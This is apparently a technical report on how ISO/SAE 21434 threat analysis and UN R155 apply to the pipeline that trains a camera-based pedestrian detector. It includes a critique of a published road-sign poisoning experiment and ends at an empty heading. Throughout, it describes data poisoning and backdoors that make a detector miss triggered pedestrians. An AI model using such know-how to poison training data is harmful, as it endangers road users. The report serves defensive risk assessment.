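# Cybersecurity threat analysis of machine learning development pipelines under ISO/SAE 21434

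## How the standard analyses a threat, and how a driving model is trained

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is an international standard written jointly by ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. It replaced an SAE guideline from 2016, and ISO still lists the first edition as current. Its central method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), involves finding the ways someone could attack a vehicle function, rating the harm each attack would cause and the effort it would take, and deciding how to respond.

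Many driving functions now depend on a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A machine learning development pipeline is the series of steps that produces such a network, from recording street scenes to creating the file that a car installs. Most of these steps take place outside the vehicle, on servers and in offices. An attacker who changes the right file there can change how every car that uses the network drives. To analyse that risk, engineers have to apply a method written for in-vehicle electronics to datasets, label files and network weights.

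### The item: a pedestrian detector

A TARA starts from an item, which ISO/SAE define as a component or set of components that implements a function at the vehicle level. Before the analysis begins, engineers write down the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and the security assumptions (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*).

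The running example is an invented car in which a camera-based pedestrian detector triggers automatic emergency braking. Its braking functions follow those that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed on an experimental vehicle in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*. The system warns the driver when the distance to an obstacle falls below a first threshold. It adds force if the driver brakes too weakly, and brakes by itself if the driver does not react.

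The item boundary encloses the front camera, the computer that runs the detector, the controller that commands braking, the brake control module, the network connecting them and the software that installs updates. The camera sends images to the detector, a neural network that marks each pedestrian with a box and a confidence score, and the controller commands braking when a marked pedestrian comes too close. The manufacturer's servers and suppliers lie outside both this boundary and the standard's formal scope, though engineers may consider them. The item definition also includes the assumptions that no other sensor triggers braking for a pedestrian, that every car of the type runs the same detector, and that the cars upload selected camera scenes to the manufacturer.

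The assumption about sensors matters most. Li and colleagues' system has lidar as well as a camera. In a car where a second sensor could trigger the brakes, a detector that missed objects would cause fewer collisions, and an attacker might have to defeat two systems. The example leaves out the second sensor to keep the route from training data to brakes short, so it is a somewhat pessimistic case.

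### From asset to treatment decision

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list seven activities in a TARA. Engineers need not follow them in strict order, since an annex of the standard allows them to start from a catalogue of possible damage and work back to the assets. The activities appear below in their usual order.

The analysis starts by identifying assets. An asset is anything that has value or contributes to value, and it has cybersecurity properties worth protecting, chiefly confidentiality, integrity and availability. Compromising one of these properties can lead to a damage scenario, which is an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user, such as a pedestrian.

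Bühl, in *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, argues that an asset is always an element together with one property. (He works for a company that sells TARA software, but his argument does not depend on the product.) An attacker who breaks the integrity of a control unit's firmware can run manipulated code in the car and may hurt people on the road, while one who breaks its confidentiality exposes the manufacturer's know-how but injures nobody. Bühl's test is whether the analyst can complete a sentence that names the property, the element, the consequence and the person who suffers it. The pedestrian detector's label files pass this test, because if someone violates their integrity, the car does not brake and a pedestrian is hurt.

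In the damage scenario used from here on, a car approaches a person crossing the road, and its detector does not report the person. The automatic brakes stay off, the driver reacts too late, and the car hits the person.

In the next activity, engineers identify threat scenarios, the potential causes of such a compromise. Many teams use STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Tampering violates integrity, and Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce its definition as "modifying something on disk, network, memory, or elsewhere". In one threat scenario for the detector, an attacker tampers with the label files, so training produces a network that overlooks pedestrians.

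Impact rating then grades the damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, gives the criteria for two of the categories. For safety, severe means life-threatening or fatal injuries, major means severe and life-threatening injuries, moderate means light or moderate injuries, and negligible means no injuries. For operational impact, severe means loss or impairment of a core vehicle function, major means loss or impairment of an important function, moderate means partial degradation of a function, and negligible means no noticeable effect.

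Two of the safety levels include life-threatening injuries. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe an older European scale, EVITA, that separates similar levels by whether the victim's survival is probable or uncertain. The standard does not set weights for the impact categories, and according to Bühl, most teams take the highest rating. If a car hits a pedestrian without braking, the safety impact is severe, so no other category can raise the overall rating.

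The safety scale comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, which covers faults, not attackers. Its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) rates each hazardous event by the severity of the injuries, how often the driving situation occurs, and whether the people involved can still avoid the harm. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or a level below A that requires only ordinary quality management. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) explains that a HARA ends in safety goals, and a TARA in treatment decisions and security goals.

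In attack path analysis, engineers write out the deliberate actions that would realise a threat scenario. They can work downwards from the attacker's aim, usually by drawing a tree, or upwards from known weaknesses in the system. In the standard's worked example, an attacker breaks into the navigation computer over Bluetooth, the navigation computer transmits malicious control signals, the gateway forwards them, and the headlamp turns off at night while the car is moving.

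### The effort an attack takes

Each path then gets an attack feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. A high rating means that the attack takes little effort. The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed one scores the effort on five factors and adds up the scores to give the attack potential. Elapsed time covers finding a vulnerability and then building and using the attack. Expertise is the attacker's skill, and knowledge of the item is how well guarded the necessary information is. Window of opportunity is the kind and duration of access to the target, and equipment is the tools needed. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values from Annex G of the standard, as do Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023) in *Risk Assessment Graphs*.

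| Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge of the item | Window of opportunity | Equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 1 day: 0 | layman: 0 | public: 0 | unlimited: 0 | standard: 0 |
| up to 1 week: 1 | proficient: 3 | restricted: 3 | easy: 1 | specialised: 4 |
| up to 1 month: 4 | expert: 6 | confidential: 7 | moderate: 4 | bespoke: 7 |
| up to 6 months: 17 | multiple experts: 8 | strictly confidential: 11 | difficult or none: 10 | multiple bespoke: 9 |
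| more than 6 months: 19 | | | | |

A sum of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or above very low. The rating falls as the sum rises because a larger sum means a harder attack.

The point values rise unevenly, most of all for elapsed time. Going from one month to six adds 13 points, almost the full width of the top band, so an attack that takes longer than a month cannot rate above medium, even if a layman could do it with an ordinary laptop. An expert who needs three weeks, public information, standard equipment and easy access scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 11, which rates as high.

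Breier and Hou add that the score depends on what others have already published. They study physical attacks on control units, where the first attacker may spend months on groundwork, while a later attacker needs only the written procedure and the same equipment. This difference alone changes the sum by up to 16 points in their examples. The same should hold for attacks on training data, since researchers publish those methods too.

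*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) uses the table to rate each step of a two-step attack. First, a malicious app from the car's app store gives the attacker a foothold. Then forged network messages make the car accelerate or brake. The app requires up to a week (1), a proficient attacker (3) and easy access (1), and the other factors score zero. The sum is 5, so the feasibility of this step is high. The forged messages require up to six months (17) and an expert (6), with zeros for the other factors, so the sum is 23 and the feasibility is low.

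The attacker needs both steps, so the analysis needs a rule for combining their ratings. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities* takes the lowest feasibility rating among the steps, which makes the whole path low. Unger and colleagues instead add up the values of all steps that must succeed together, and the total for this path passes 25, which makes it very low. Both rules are defensible, because a path is at least as hard as its hardest step, and two steps also take more work than one. The choice matters for pipeline attacks, which nearly always have several steps. Where an attacker can choose between separate paths to the same result, the standard's example gives the threat scenario the highest feasibility among them.

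### Risk value and treatment

The risk value combines impact and feasibility into a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Annex H of the standard contains an example matrix, and Marques et al. and Unger et al. both print it with the same numbers. The column headings here also show the Annex G sums.

| Impact | Very low feasibility (25 and above) | Low (20 to 24) | Medium (14 to 19) | High (0 to 13) |
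| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the headlamp example, a collision in the dark has severe impact and the Bluetooth path has medium feasibility, so the risk value is 4. A second attack floods the network with messages and leaves the headlamps stuck on low beam. Its impact is moderate and its feasibility is low, so the risk value is 2.

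Only the top row applies to the pedestrian detector, because the impact is severe however the attacker gets in. The feasibility rating alone therefore determines whether the risk value is 2, 3, 4 or 5. Any doubt about how to score the time or access that a poisoning attack needs directly affects the risk value.

The value table and the matrix are examples from the standard's informative annexes, not requirements, and other teams have changed them. *SoK* drops elapsed time from the sum because most of the camera attacks it covers exploit fixed properties of the hardware. It replaces the window of opportunity with the distance from which researchers had tested each attack. It also computes its own matrix, which gives a severe impact with very low feasibility a risk value of 1, where Annex H gives 2. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities* adds a time level for three months, moves the limits between the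 feasibility bands to 10, 20 and 30, and expresses risk in words.

Such changes can alter a result. The second attack in *Monitoring Vulnerabilities* goes through the infotainment browser to steal personal data, and its two hardest steps score 26 and 27. The attack's feasibility is low under that paper's limits but very low under those of Annex G. With the Annex G rating, a severe privacy impact would yield a risk value of 2 instead of 3 under the Annex H matrix. Two risk values are therefore comparable only if the analysts used the same tables.

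The analysis ends with a decision on how to treat each risk. Engineers can avoid a risk by removing its source, reduce it with countermeasures, share it through contracts or insurance, or retain it. If they share a risk, or retain it based on an assumption, they record the reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which they may have to monitor later. If they reduce it, they set a cybersecurity goal, a top-level requirement tied to one or more threat scenarios. For the detector, one goal could be that nobody can alter label files unnoticed between the annotator and the training run.

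### Five stages from the street to the car

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), written for the chip maker Qualcomm, describes how the industry builds driving models. It calls the process a data flywheel because each model helps gather the data for the next. Weiß, Navalgund and colleagues (2025), in *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles*, built a small open version of such a pipeline and tested it on wheeled robots in a laboratory car park. Their work is therefore a good guide to the parts of a pipeline but a weaker one to what carmakers do in production.

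Data collection is the first stage. Engineers specify what the dataset must contain, such as countries, weather, daylight and types of road, and plan drives that fill the gaps at the lowest cost. Customers' cars supply far more data. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026. People can't review that much data by hand. Waymo used an automatic critic to search more than 100 million autonomous miles for poor driving decisions.

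Selection and labelling therefore rely heavily on software. Models that process both images and text pick out useful scenes. Automatic labelling models, which run on servers and can be much larger than any model in a car, draw boxes around pedestrians, vehicles and signs. People verify the difficult cases, and other software checks label quality. For the pedestrian detector, a label is a box on an image with the word "pedestrian" attached, and the detector is trained as if every label were correct.

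In this stage engineers also split the data into three parts, one for training, one for choosing between versions of the model, and one for the final test. Weiß and colleagues put annotation and splitting into the same preparation step. In such a pipeline, someone who corrupts labels before the split corrupts both the training data and the test data. The finished detector could then score well because the test data contains the same errors.

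Training turns the labelled images into weights, the long list of numbers that determines what the network does. Software first resizes and normalises the images and creates altered copies for variety. A computing cluster then runs the network over them repeatedly, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the network's boxes move closer to the labelled ones. Engineers usually run many experiments in parallel with different settings and keep the best result. They cannot read the weights as they would program code, so they cannot tell from the numbers whether the detector will miss a particular kind of pedestrian.

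Engineers evaluate the trained model on data it has not seen, and a model that meets the criteria goes into the model registry, a versioned store for approved models. In Weiß and colleagues' design, the registry also records each model's performance figures and compatible hardware. The release software checks the registry for the next version to send out.

In the same design, a server releases the model over the air. It determines which version suits each vehicle and can send it to a few vehicles before the rest. Software in the vehicle requests updates from the server, checks that the version is compatible, installs it, runs an integrity check and reports back. The manufacturer then monitors the model in use. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how the system identifies wrong predictions and labelling errors on the road and returns those scenes for relabelling, before engineers retrain the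 model and release it again.

The loop repairs mistakes that the cars detect. But if a car uses its own detector to decide which scenes to upload, a detector that misses certain pedestrians with high confidence may never flag them, and the next dataset would lack the images that could correct it.

Each stage gives the example one asset to protect, and in every case the property at stake is integrity.

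| Stage | Asset | How an attacker's change leads to the missed pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Camera scenes from the cars | Misleading scenes enter the dataset |
| Selection and labelling | Label files | Pedestrians in the training images have no box, or a wrong one |
| Training | Training code, settings and unfinished weights | The cluster produces a different detector from the one the engineers specified |
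| Evaluation and registry | Approved model file and its record | A different model takes the place of the approved one |
| Release | Update package and installed model | Cars run an altered detector |

Attacks on the first two assets are data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning often involves tampering, such as editing stored labels, but a person can also poison the dataset without modifying any file, by staging a misleading scene in front of a passing camera. For the assets further down the table, the attacker does not need the data and can tamper with code, weights or packages directly.

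Either route can leave a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. A detector with a backdoor might find every pedestrian except those carrying a bag with a certain printed pattern. On test images without the pattern, it would perform as well as a clean model, so it would enter the registry with good test results.

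## Whether a training pipeline falls within the standard

An attacker can plant such a backdoor without going near a car, but ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard about cars. Carmakers therefore need to know what the standard covers before they can decide whether the attack belongs in their TARA.

### What the scope leaves out

The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 covers only the electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles, including their components and interfaces. Under Clause 1, the standard applies to these systems from concept to decommissioning if their development or modification began after it was published. Clause 4 includes aftermarket and service parts but excludes prototypes. Systems external to the vehicle, such as back-end servers, "can be considered for cybersecurity purposes but are not in the ...".

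A labelling site is an office with workstations, a file server and annotators, and a cloud cluster is a group of rented computers in a data centre. Neither is an electronic system in a vehicle, and the cluster closely resembles the back-end server in the example. Labelling and training are development work, and Clause 1 includes product development, but the clause refers to developing the vehicle's electronics. Engineers have to follow the standard when they develop the detector, but their offices and computers do not become items that need their own TARA.

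The boundary has some odd results. A customer's car that uploads camera scenes is a series-production vehicle, so its recording function is in scope. A test car built to record street scenes may count as a prototype and fall outside, even though its images go into the same dataset. The detector's weights come into scope when they are installed on the car's computer, because there they are software that takes part in braking and so a component of the item. Before installation, the identical file is in the model registry, on a server outside the scope. Altering the file in either place causes the same damage scenario, with the same severe impact.

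ISO/SAE 21434 permits engineers to consider external systems but does not require it, so a team can comply whether or not it analyses the training pipeline. This is a weakness, because Clause 4 states that performing the standard's activities on items and components addresses unreasonable vehicle cybersecurity risk. For a detector trained on corrupted labels, that is true only if someone has traced the risk back beyond the vehicle.

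### Tools, information security and suppliers

Parts of the pipeline can still come under the standard through its organisational clauses, which contain requirements (coded RQ) and recommendations (coded RC). Only the requirements bind a company that claims to follow the standard. Clause 5.4.5, on tool management, contains requirement RQ-05-14 and recommendation RC-05-15. Clause 5.4.6, on information security management, contains only a recommendation, RC-05-16. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) lists these provisions in a clause-by-clause comparison of the standard with a general catalogue of security controls.

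The aim of tool management, as ISO/SAE put it, is evidence that the use of tools "does not adversely affect cybersecurity". The consultancy Model Engineers' *Tool Management for Compliance* explains that this covers development, production and maintenance tools. The labelling program, the training framework and the script that exports the weights are all development tools. A manufacturer could reasonably have to show who can change them and which versions produced a given detector. (ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in vehicles, also requires confidence in labelling tools.)

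Tool management does not cover the data, though. If an annotator uses the ordinary delete function to remove the boxes around certain pedestrians, the annotation program and the framework that trains on the resulting file are both working as designed.

The standard's clause on information security management seems the natural place to cover data, but it contains only a recommendation, RC-05-16, which may be narrower than the clause's title. The Secure Controls Framework matches RC-05-16 to controls for demonstrating conformity and producing work products, and ISO/SAE use "work products" to mean the results of cybersecurity activities, such as a TARA report. If this reading is right, the recommendation protects the report that describes the label files but not the files themselves.

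Clause 7 deals with suppliers. Verifysoft's *ISO/SAE 21434 "Road vehicles"*, an article from a software tool vendor, quotes two of its provisions. Customers must evaluate whether a candidate supplier can work to the standard, and the supplier should provide a record of its cybersecurity capability, which can include evidence on information security. ISO/SAE define a customer as a person or organisation that receives a service or product, so a carmaker that buys labelling is a customer. The two sides set out who does what in a cybersecurity interface agreement. *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), from the German car industry association (VDA), offers a model agreement. It allows companies to manage internal suppliers in the same way as external ones, so a carmaker could apply it to its own data centre.

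Clause 7 divides cybersecurity activities for an item or component between customer and supplier. A brake controller supplier plainly has such activities, but it is unclear whether an annotation company that delivers images labelled with bounding boxes does, unless the carmaker has already decided that the labels matter to the item's security. The carmaker can pass a requirement down to a supplier under Clause 7, but only after a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) has produced it.

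### Who performs the analysis

If the carmaker buys the pedestrian detector from a supplier that trained it, neither company can rate a labelling attack alone, because only the carmaker knows that no other sensor triggers the brakes and only the supplier knows who labelled the images.

VDA makes the manufacturer responsible for the TARA. The supplier performs its own TARA "out of context", based on generic assumptions about the vehicle, and uses it only to verify the manufacturer's goals and requirements. This should work for threats the manufacturer has already thought of, but it is poorly suited to threats that only the supplier can notice.

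Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, drew on industry projects and discussions with practitioners at seven or more automotive companies. They found that the standard does not specify who performs the TARA or how much the two sides share. Companies share as little as they can because TARA results are sensitive, and the researchers knew of no common format for sharing them. They propose a permanent process to coordinate the exchange. The interface agreement would list the information each side needs, such as the assumed steps of an attack path.

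Grimm and colleagues also noticed a problem with the standard's definition of a cybersecurity incident as a situation "in the field" that can involve the exploitation of a vulnerability. If "in the field" means during operation, the definition excludes events during development. A break-in at the training cluster would then not count as an incident, even if the intruder altered a detector that was later installed in every car.

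Song, Woo and colleagues (2026) divide the work in more detail in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*. They argue that ISO/SAE prescribe what to do in a TARA but leave companies to decide much of how to do it. In their model, the supplier lists its system's assets during the concept phase and records what each one does, when it is created and where it originates. The manufacturer merges the lists from all its suppliers, looks for missing assets and rates the impact again for the whole vehicle. During product development, suppliers report vulnerabilities in the hardware and software they have chosen, and they and the manufacturer extend the attack paths.

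The detector's weights originate in the training cluster, so a supplier that fills in the origin field has already begun to analyze the pipeline. However, Song and colleagues had control units and network signals in mind. They tried the model on a rear driving control unit in a virtual vehicle and asked experts to judge it, which tested whether the procedure is practical but not whether it would catch a poisoned dataset.

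### Data and models as assets

The most direct way to bring a training pipeline within the standard is to list its data and model as assets when defining and analysing the item. ISO/SAE 21434's definitions of an asset and an attack path do not mention the vehicle; only the damage scenario must involve it. A label file contributes to the value of the detector, and a collision without braking is a damage scenario, so the definitions do not rule out the label file as an asset.

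Engineers could instead name the installed detector as the only asset and treat the corrupted labels as the start of an attack path that ends in the car. Every asset then lies inside the item boundary, as a strict reader of Clause 4 would want. The risk value should be the same, because the attacker's steps and the pedestrian's injuries are unchanged.

The choice of assets affects the cybersecurity goals. If the installed detector is the only asset, the obvious goal is that the car runs only the model the manufacturer approved. A detector poisoned before approval would still meet that goal. If the label files are also assets, the team has to set a goal for them too, which is why the pedestrian example lists an asset for each stage of the pipeline.

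### The case for leaving the pipeline out

Development sites already have security standards, and relying on them is defensible. ISO/IEC 27001 is the general standard for managing information security in an organisation, and TISAX is the car industry's scheme for assessing it at suppliers. ISO sells ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/IEC 27001 as a package, the first to secure vehicles and the second to secure the organisation. Under this approach, a TARA should state an assumption, such as that only authorised people can change the label files, and site auditors should check whether it is true.

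There is also a practical reason. ISO/SAE 21434 describes cybersecurity engineering from the perspective of a single item, but one cluster may train networks for a dozen items. A dozen teams would then analyse the same cluster and probably disagree on its feasibility ratings.

The standard allows such an assumption in a cybersecurity claim. The cybersecurity concept fits less well. It can contain requirements on the item's operational environment, but according to the standard, operational use "can include" use in a vehicle function, in production, or in service and repair. The list omits development, although "can include" does not exclude it.

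The argument is strong for the cluster, where the main worry is an intruder, because information security staff know far more about intruders than brake engineers do. It is weaker for labels. An annotator who mislabels images on purpose has authorised access, so the attack succeeds even though the assumption is true. Someone who stages a misleading scene in front of a passing camera doesn't breach a site. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor has no particular reason to know that missing boxes on one type of image can stop a car from braking.

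A sensible split would leave site protection to information security and use the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to trace how a training label can affect braking. Without that analysis, the people who protect the sites cannot tell how strong the protection has to be.

### What the second edition will change

The working group responsible for the standard has decided to keep external systems out of it. Its co-convener presented the decisions in December 2025 in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025). The new edition will keep the current scope and structure, refer to other standards that apply to external systems, and clarify how the item depends on such systems. The group will update Clause 5 where necessary.

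Supplier-side analysis gets more attention. Krzeszewski lists guidance on TARAs from a supplier's viewpoint, on out-of-context work with partial information, and on a new concept of a "generic component". The group plans at least two worked examples, so that readers don't treat a single one as a blueprint, and may publish them separately. The supplier guidance could help a company that trains detectors for several carmakers. A labelling company would gain less, because it does not make a component.

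The published timetables differ. Krzeszewski expected development to start in 2026 and take three years or more. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*, a blog post from a training company, puts the end of development in 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2029. That publication date fits Krzeszewski's timetable only if everything goes quickly. Krzeszewski is much closer to the work, so it is safest to assume that the 2021 edition will apply until at least 2029.

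### What UN Regulation No. 155 adds

Carmakers must also satisfy a regulation that reaches further than the standard, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It requires a manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system before an authority can approve a new vehicle type. The current version includes Supplement 3, in force since 10 January 2025. Grimm and colleagues report that UNECE's interpretation document describes compliance with ISO/SAE 21434 as a good way to comply with the regulation at least in part. The pipeline falls under the part of the regulation that compliance with the standard does not cover.

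Under the regulation, the management system must cover the development, production and post-production phases. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that considers interactions with any external systems, all the threats in Part A of Annex 5, and any other relevant risk. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done so. The regulation therefore requires engineers to consider at least how the vehicle interacts with external systems, while the standard makes considering those systems optional.

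Manufacturers must also identify and manage supplier-related risks, and show how they handle dependencies on contracted suppliers, service providers and their own sub-organisations. A labelling company is a service provider and an in-house data centre is part of a sub-organisation, so the requirement covers both. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only manufacturers can obtain approval. They therefore have to pass security requirements on to any supplier that could introduce a risk to the vehicle type, and the agency points them to Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 for this.

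Five entries in Annex 5 bear most directly on the pipeline. The last column applies them to the pedestrian detector.

| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation | Possible form in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | Staff abuse their privileges on a back-end server | Controls that minimise the risk of insider attack (M1) | An employee with write access edits label files |
| 1.2 | An outsider gains access to the server over the internet | Controls that minimise unauthorised access (M2) | An intruder changes the training code |
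| 1.3 | Someone gains unauthorised physical access to the server | System design and access control (M8) | A visitor loads altered images from a USB stick |
| 12.3 | Someone manipulates software before an update process that is itself intact | Secure software update procedures (M16) | The release server sends out a detector that was already corrupt |
| 27.1 | Hardware or software contains something engineered to enable an attack | Best practices for software and hardware development (M23) | A supplier delivers a detector with a backdoor |

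UNECE places the server entries under a heading about back-end servers "related to vehicles in the field". The server that sends out updates clearly qualifies. There is a decent case for including the training cluster, since it trains on scenes uploaded by customers' cars and produces the models those cars run. The case for an annotation contractor's file server is weaker. However, a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the heading to exclude a server, because the risk assessment must also include any relevant risk beyond the listed entries.

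Entry 12.3 describes a poisoned detector almost exactly, but the mitigation it lists, secure update procedures, does little against poisoning. These procedures typically depend on a digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed the file since the manufacturer signed it. If the labels were corrupt before training, the manufacturer signs a corrupt detector and every car accepts it. Under the regulation, manufacturers must find another appropriate mitigation where the listed one is not sufficient, so they need more than signed updates to address poisoning.

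Regulators have begun to discuss software development. In September 2025 the United Kingdom proposed a supplement to close two gaps in UN R155, one on software development and one on vehicles whose operation a separate organisation oversees, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. A British follow-up in April 2026 addressed these operators, which the rules on supplier risk don't cover because they are the manufacturer's customers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the threats it would add to Annex 5 concern messages, communication channels and access to vehicle systems. A formal proposal for a Supplement 5 in July 2026 gives guidance on vehicles that another company has converted (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026)). Neither 2026 proposal is about training data.

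### Two published analyses

Two TARAs from 2025 give an idea of how engineers draw the boundary in practice. In *Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Della Monica, Munjal and colleagues (2025) examined nearly the same function as the pedestrian example to find which typical components, and which connections between them, could be targets. From eleven papers they extracted features in three layers: detection (radar, lidar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors), communication (the car's links to other vehicles and to infrastructure) and processing (the onboard computer, the control units and "machine learning algorithms").

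Machine learning therefore appears as a part of the car, like the radar. None of the three layers includes training data, labels or the computers that train the model. Della Monica and colleagues entered the components and connections of their chosen architecture into Medini, an analysis program that generated a list of threats. They then rated the threats in a spreadsheet. A program like this finds threats only to what its user has entered, so tampering with label files could come up only if somebody had entered the place where the labels are stored.

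Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) come closer to the problem in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They develop a TARA for self-driving vehicles and criticise existing methods for neglecting, among other things, data-dependent decisions. In their introduction, they list the poisoning of AI models among the attacks that researchers have recorded. Their improvements address other issues, though. They give privacy more weight, account for the vehicle's level of automation, and measure how far the ratings depend on the experts who make them.

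In the procedure that Benyahya and colleagues build on, analysts look for assets within the item boundary. The item in their demonstration is the processing unit of an automated driving system, so a dataset in a data centre falls outside the search. Poisoning is one of the dangers that motivate the paper, but the things an attacker would poison have no natural place on its asset list.

Neither method would need much change to cover a training pipeline. Benyahya and colleagues identify threats by examining each element of a data flow diagram, and Medini uses a similar diagram. If engineers added the labelling site and the training cluster as external elements, with arrows for the labels going into the cluster and the weights coming out, they should find tampering with the labels or weights among the threats to rate.

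## A road-sign poisoning experiment rated by the standard's methods

Engineers who identify training-data tampering as a threat must rate how hard it is to carry out, but they have few measurements to go on. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) poisoned a network that recognises road signs and recorded what the attack required. Their figures are detailed enough for a reader to apply the methods of ISO/SAE 21434, although they did not use the standard's scales themselves.

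### Half the training set

Schröder and Breier trained the network on German road-sign photographs to name the sign in a 30-by-30-pixel picture. Two layers pick out local patterns such as edges, and two more use those patterns to choose a sign. Judging by the layer sizes they report, the network has about 1.4 million weights, which was small even in 2024.

The researchers carried out the attack with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library of ready-made attacks and defences. They poisoned a randomly chosen half of the training images and assigned them all label 10. They aimed to create a backdoor, so that the network might classify a stop sign carrying the trigger as a speed limit sign. They ran the experiment on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor, 16 GB of memory and a GeForce RTX 3060 Ti, a graphics card for home users. They gave the network no defences because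 they wanted to find the most damage an attack could do and the least effort it would take.

| Measure | Meaning | Clean data | Poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all images that the network names correctly | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Average precision | Share of the network's reports of a given sign that are right | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Average recall | Share of a given sign's images that the network finds | 0.94 | 0.02 |
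| F1 score | Precision and recall combined into one number | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Training and attack together took just over 17 minutes (1,037.23 seconds) and used 9% of the processor and about 8,138 MB of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier also counted 21 attack steps, which are sub-goals such as choosing a backdoor or training a substitute network to practise on. Ten cover what the attacker has to know, six cover reaching the goal and five cover aiming at a particular label. They class the risk as critical on a three-level scale from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, a rating that calls for countermeasures as fast as possible.

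The 17 minutes overstate the attacker's time by including the training of the network, which the carmaker's own cluster does in a real pipeline. But they leave out the time Schröder and Breier spent preparing the attack. An intruder would also first have to reach a carmaker's data, which the experiment did not measure because Schröder and Breier already had the dataset on their own machine.

### Figures that do not add up

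Schröder and Breier report the extent of damage as 4.62, which they describe as the sum of the four poisoned measures, each subtracted from 1. The printed values give 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89. Rounding can't explain the gap, since four numbers that are each at most 1 cannot add up to more than 4. For the clean network, the printed values give 0.22, but Schröder and Breier report 0.1. A fifth measure left out of the table could explain the first gap but not the second, because adding a measure cannot lower the sum. Perhaps the sums and the table come from different runs. It is safer to rely on the individual measures than on the total.

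The number of signs is also inconsistent. Schröder and Breier describe a dataset of 133,000 images with 70 labels, but their network has 43 outputs, too few for 70 signs. They probably trained on the widely used public version of the German benchmark, which has 43 classes. The printed recall of 0.02 also fits 43 signs better than 70. A network that gives every image the same label gets one sign entirely right and all the others wrong, so its average recall is 1 divided by the number of signs. That is 0.023 for 43 signs and 0.014 for 70, which would round to 0.01.

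A third discrepancy matters more for a threat analysis. Schröder and Breier call their attack a clean-label backdoor, which means the altered images keep their correct labels and a person who checks them finds nothing wrong. Yet they write that they assigned random images to label 10, which would give most of those images a wrong label. Anyone who counted the labels would notice that half of the dataset was labeled as the same sign.

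A network with 6% accuracy would fail any acceptance test, so no carmaker would put it in a car. The 6% may refer only to images with the trigger, since Schröder and Breier take the result to mean that each image with a backdoor gets a different label. In that case the poisoned network may have classified ordinary signs well, but they do not report its accuracy on them. Under either reading, the experiment measures how much effort the attack takes, not whether it would go unnoticed.

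### Effort in seconds, megabytes and steps

Schröder and Breier wanted a single risk value but concluded that they could not produce one. They followed ISO/IEC 27004:2016, a standard for measuring information security, in which analysts combine raw measurements step by step into one indicator to base a decision on. This works for damage, at least in principle, because all four measures run from 0 to 1.

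Schröder and Breier measure the attack's effort in seconds, percentage of processor use, megabytes and steps. These measures have no common unit, and most have no upper limit to scale them against. The researchers also had no measurements of other attacks, so they could not tell whether 21 steps is many or few. They therefore report steps, time and hardware use separately, alongside the damage, and leave the reader to weigh them. The step count also combines unlike tasks, since choosing a backdoor counts as much as training a substitute network.

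The attack-potential table in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 converts every kind of effort into points. Moving from a proficient attacker to an expert adds 3 points, and so does moving from public to restricted information, but no experiment has shown that the two steps are equally hard. The point values are a convention, which is good enough for ranking threats within one company if everyone applies it the same way. They are a weaker basis for an absolute statement such as "this attack is unlikely".

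### The attack-potential rating

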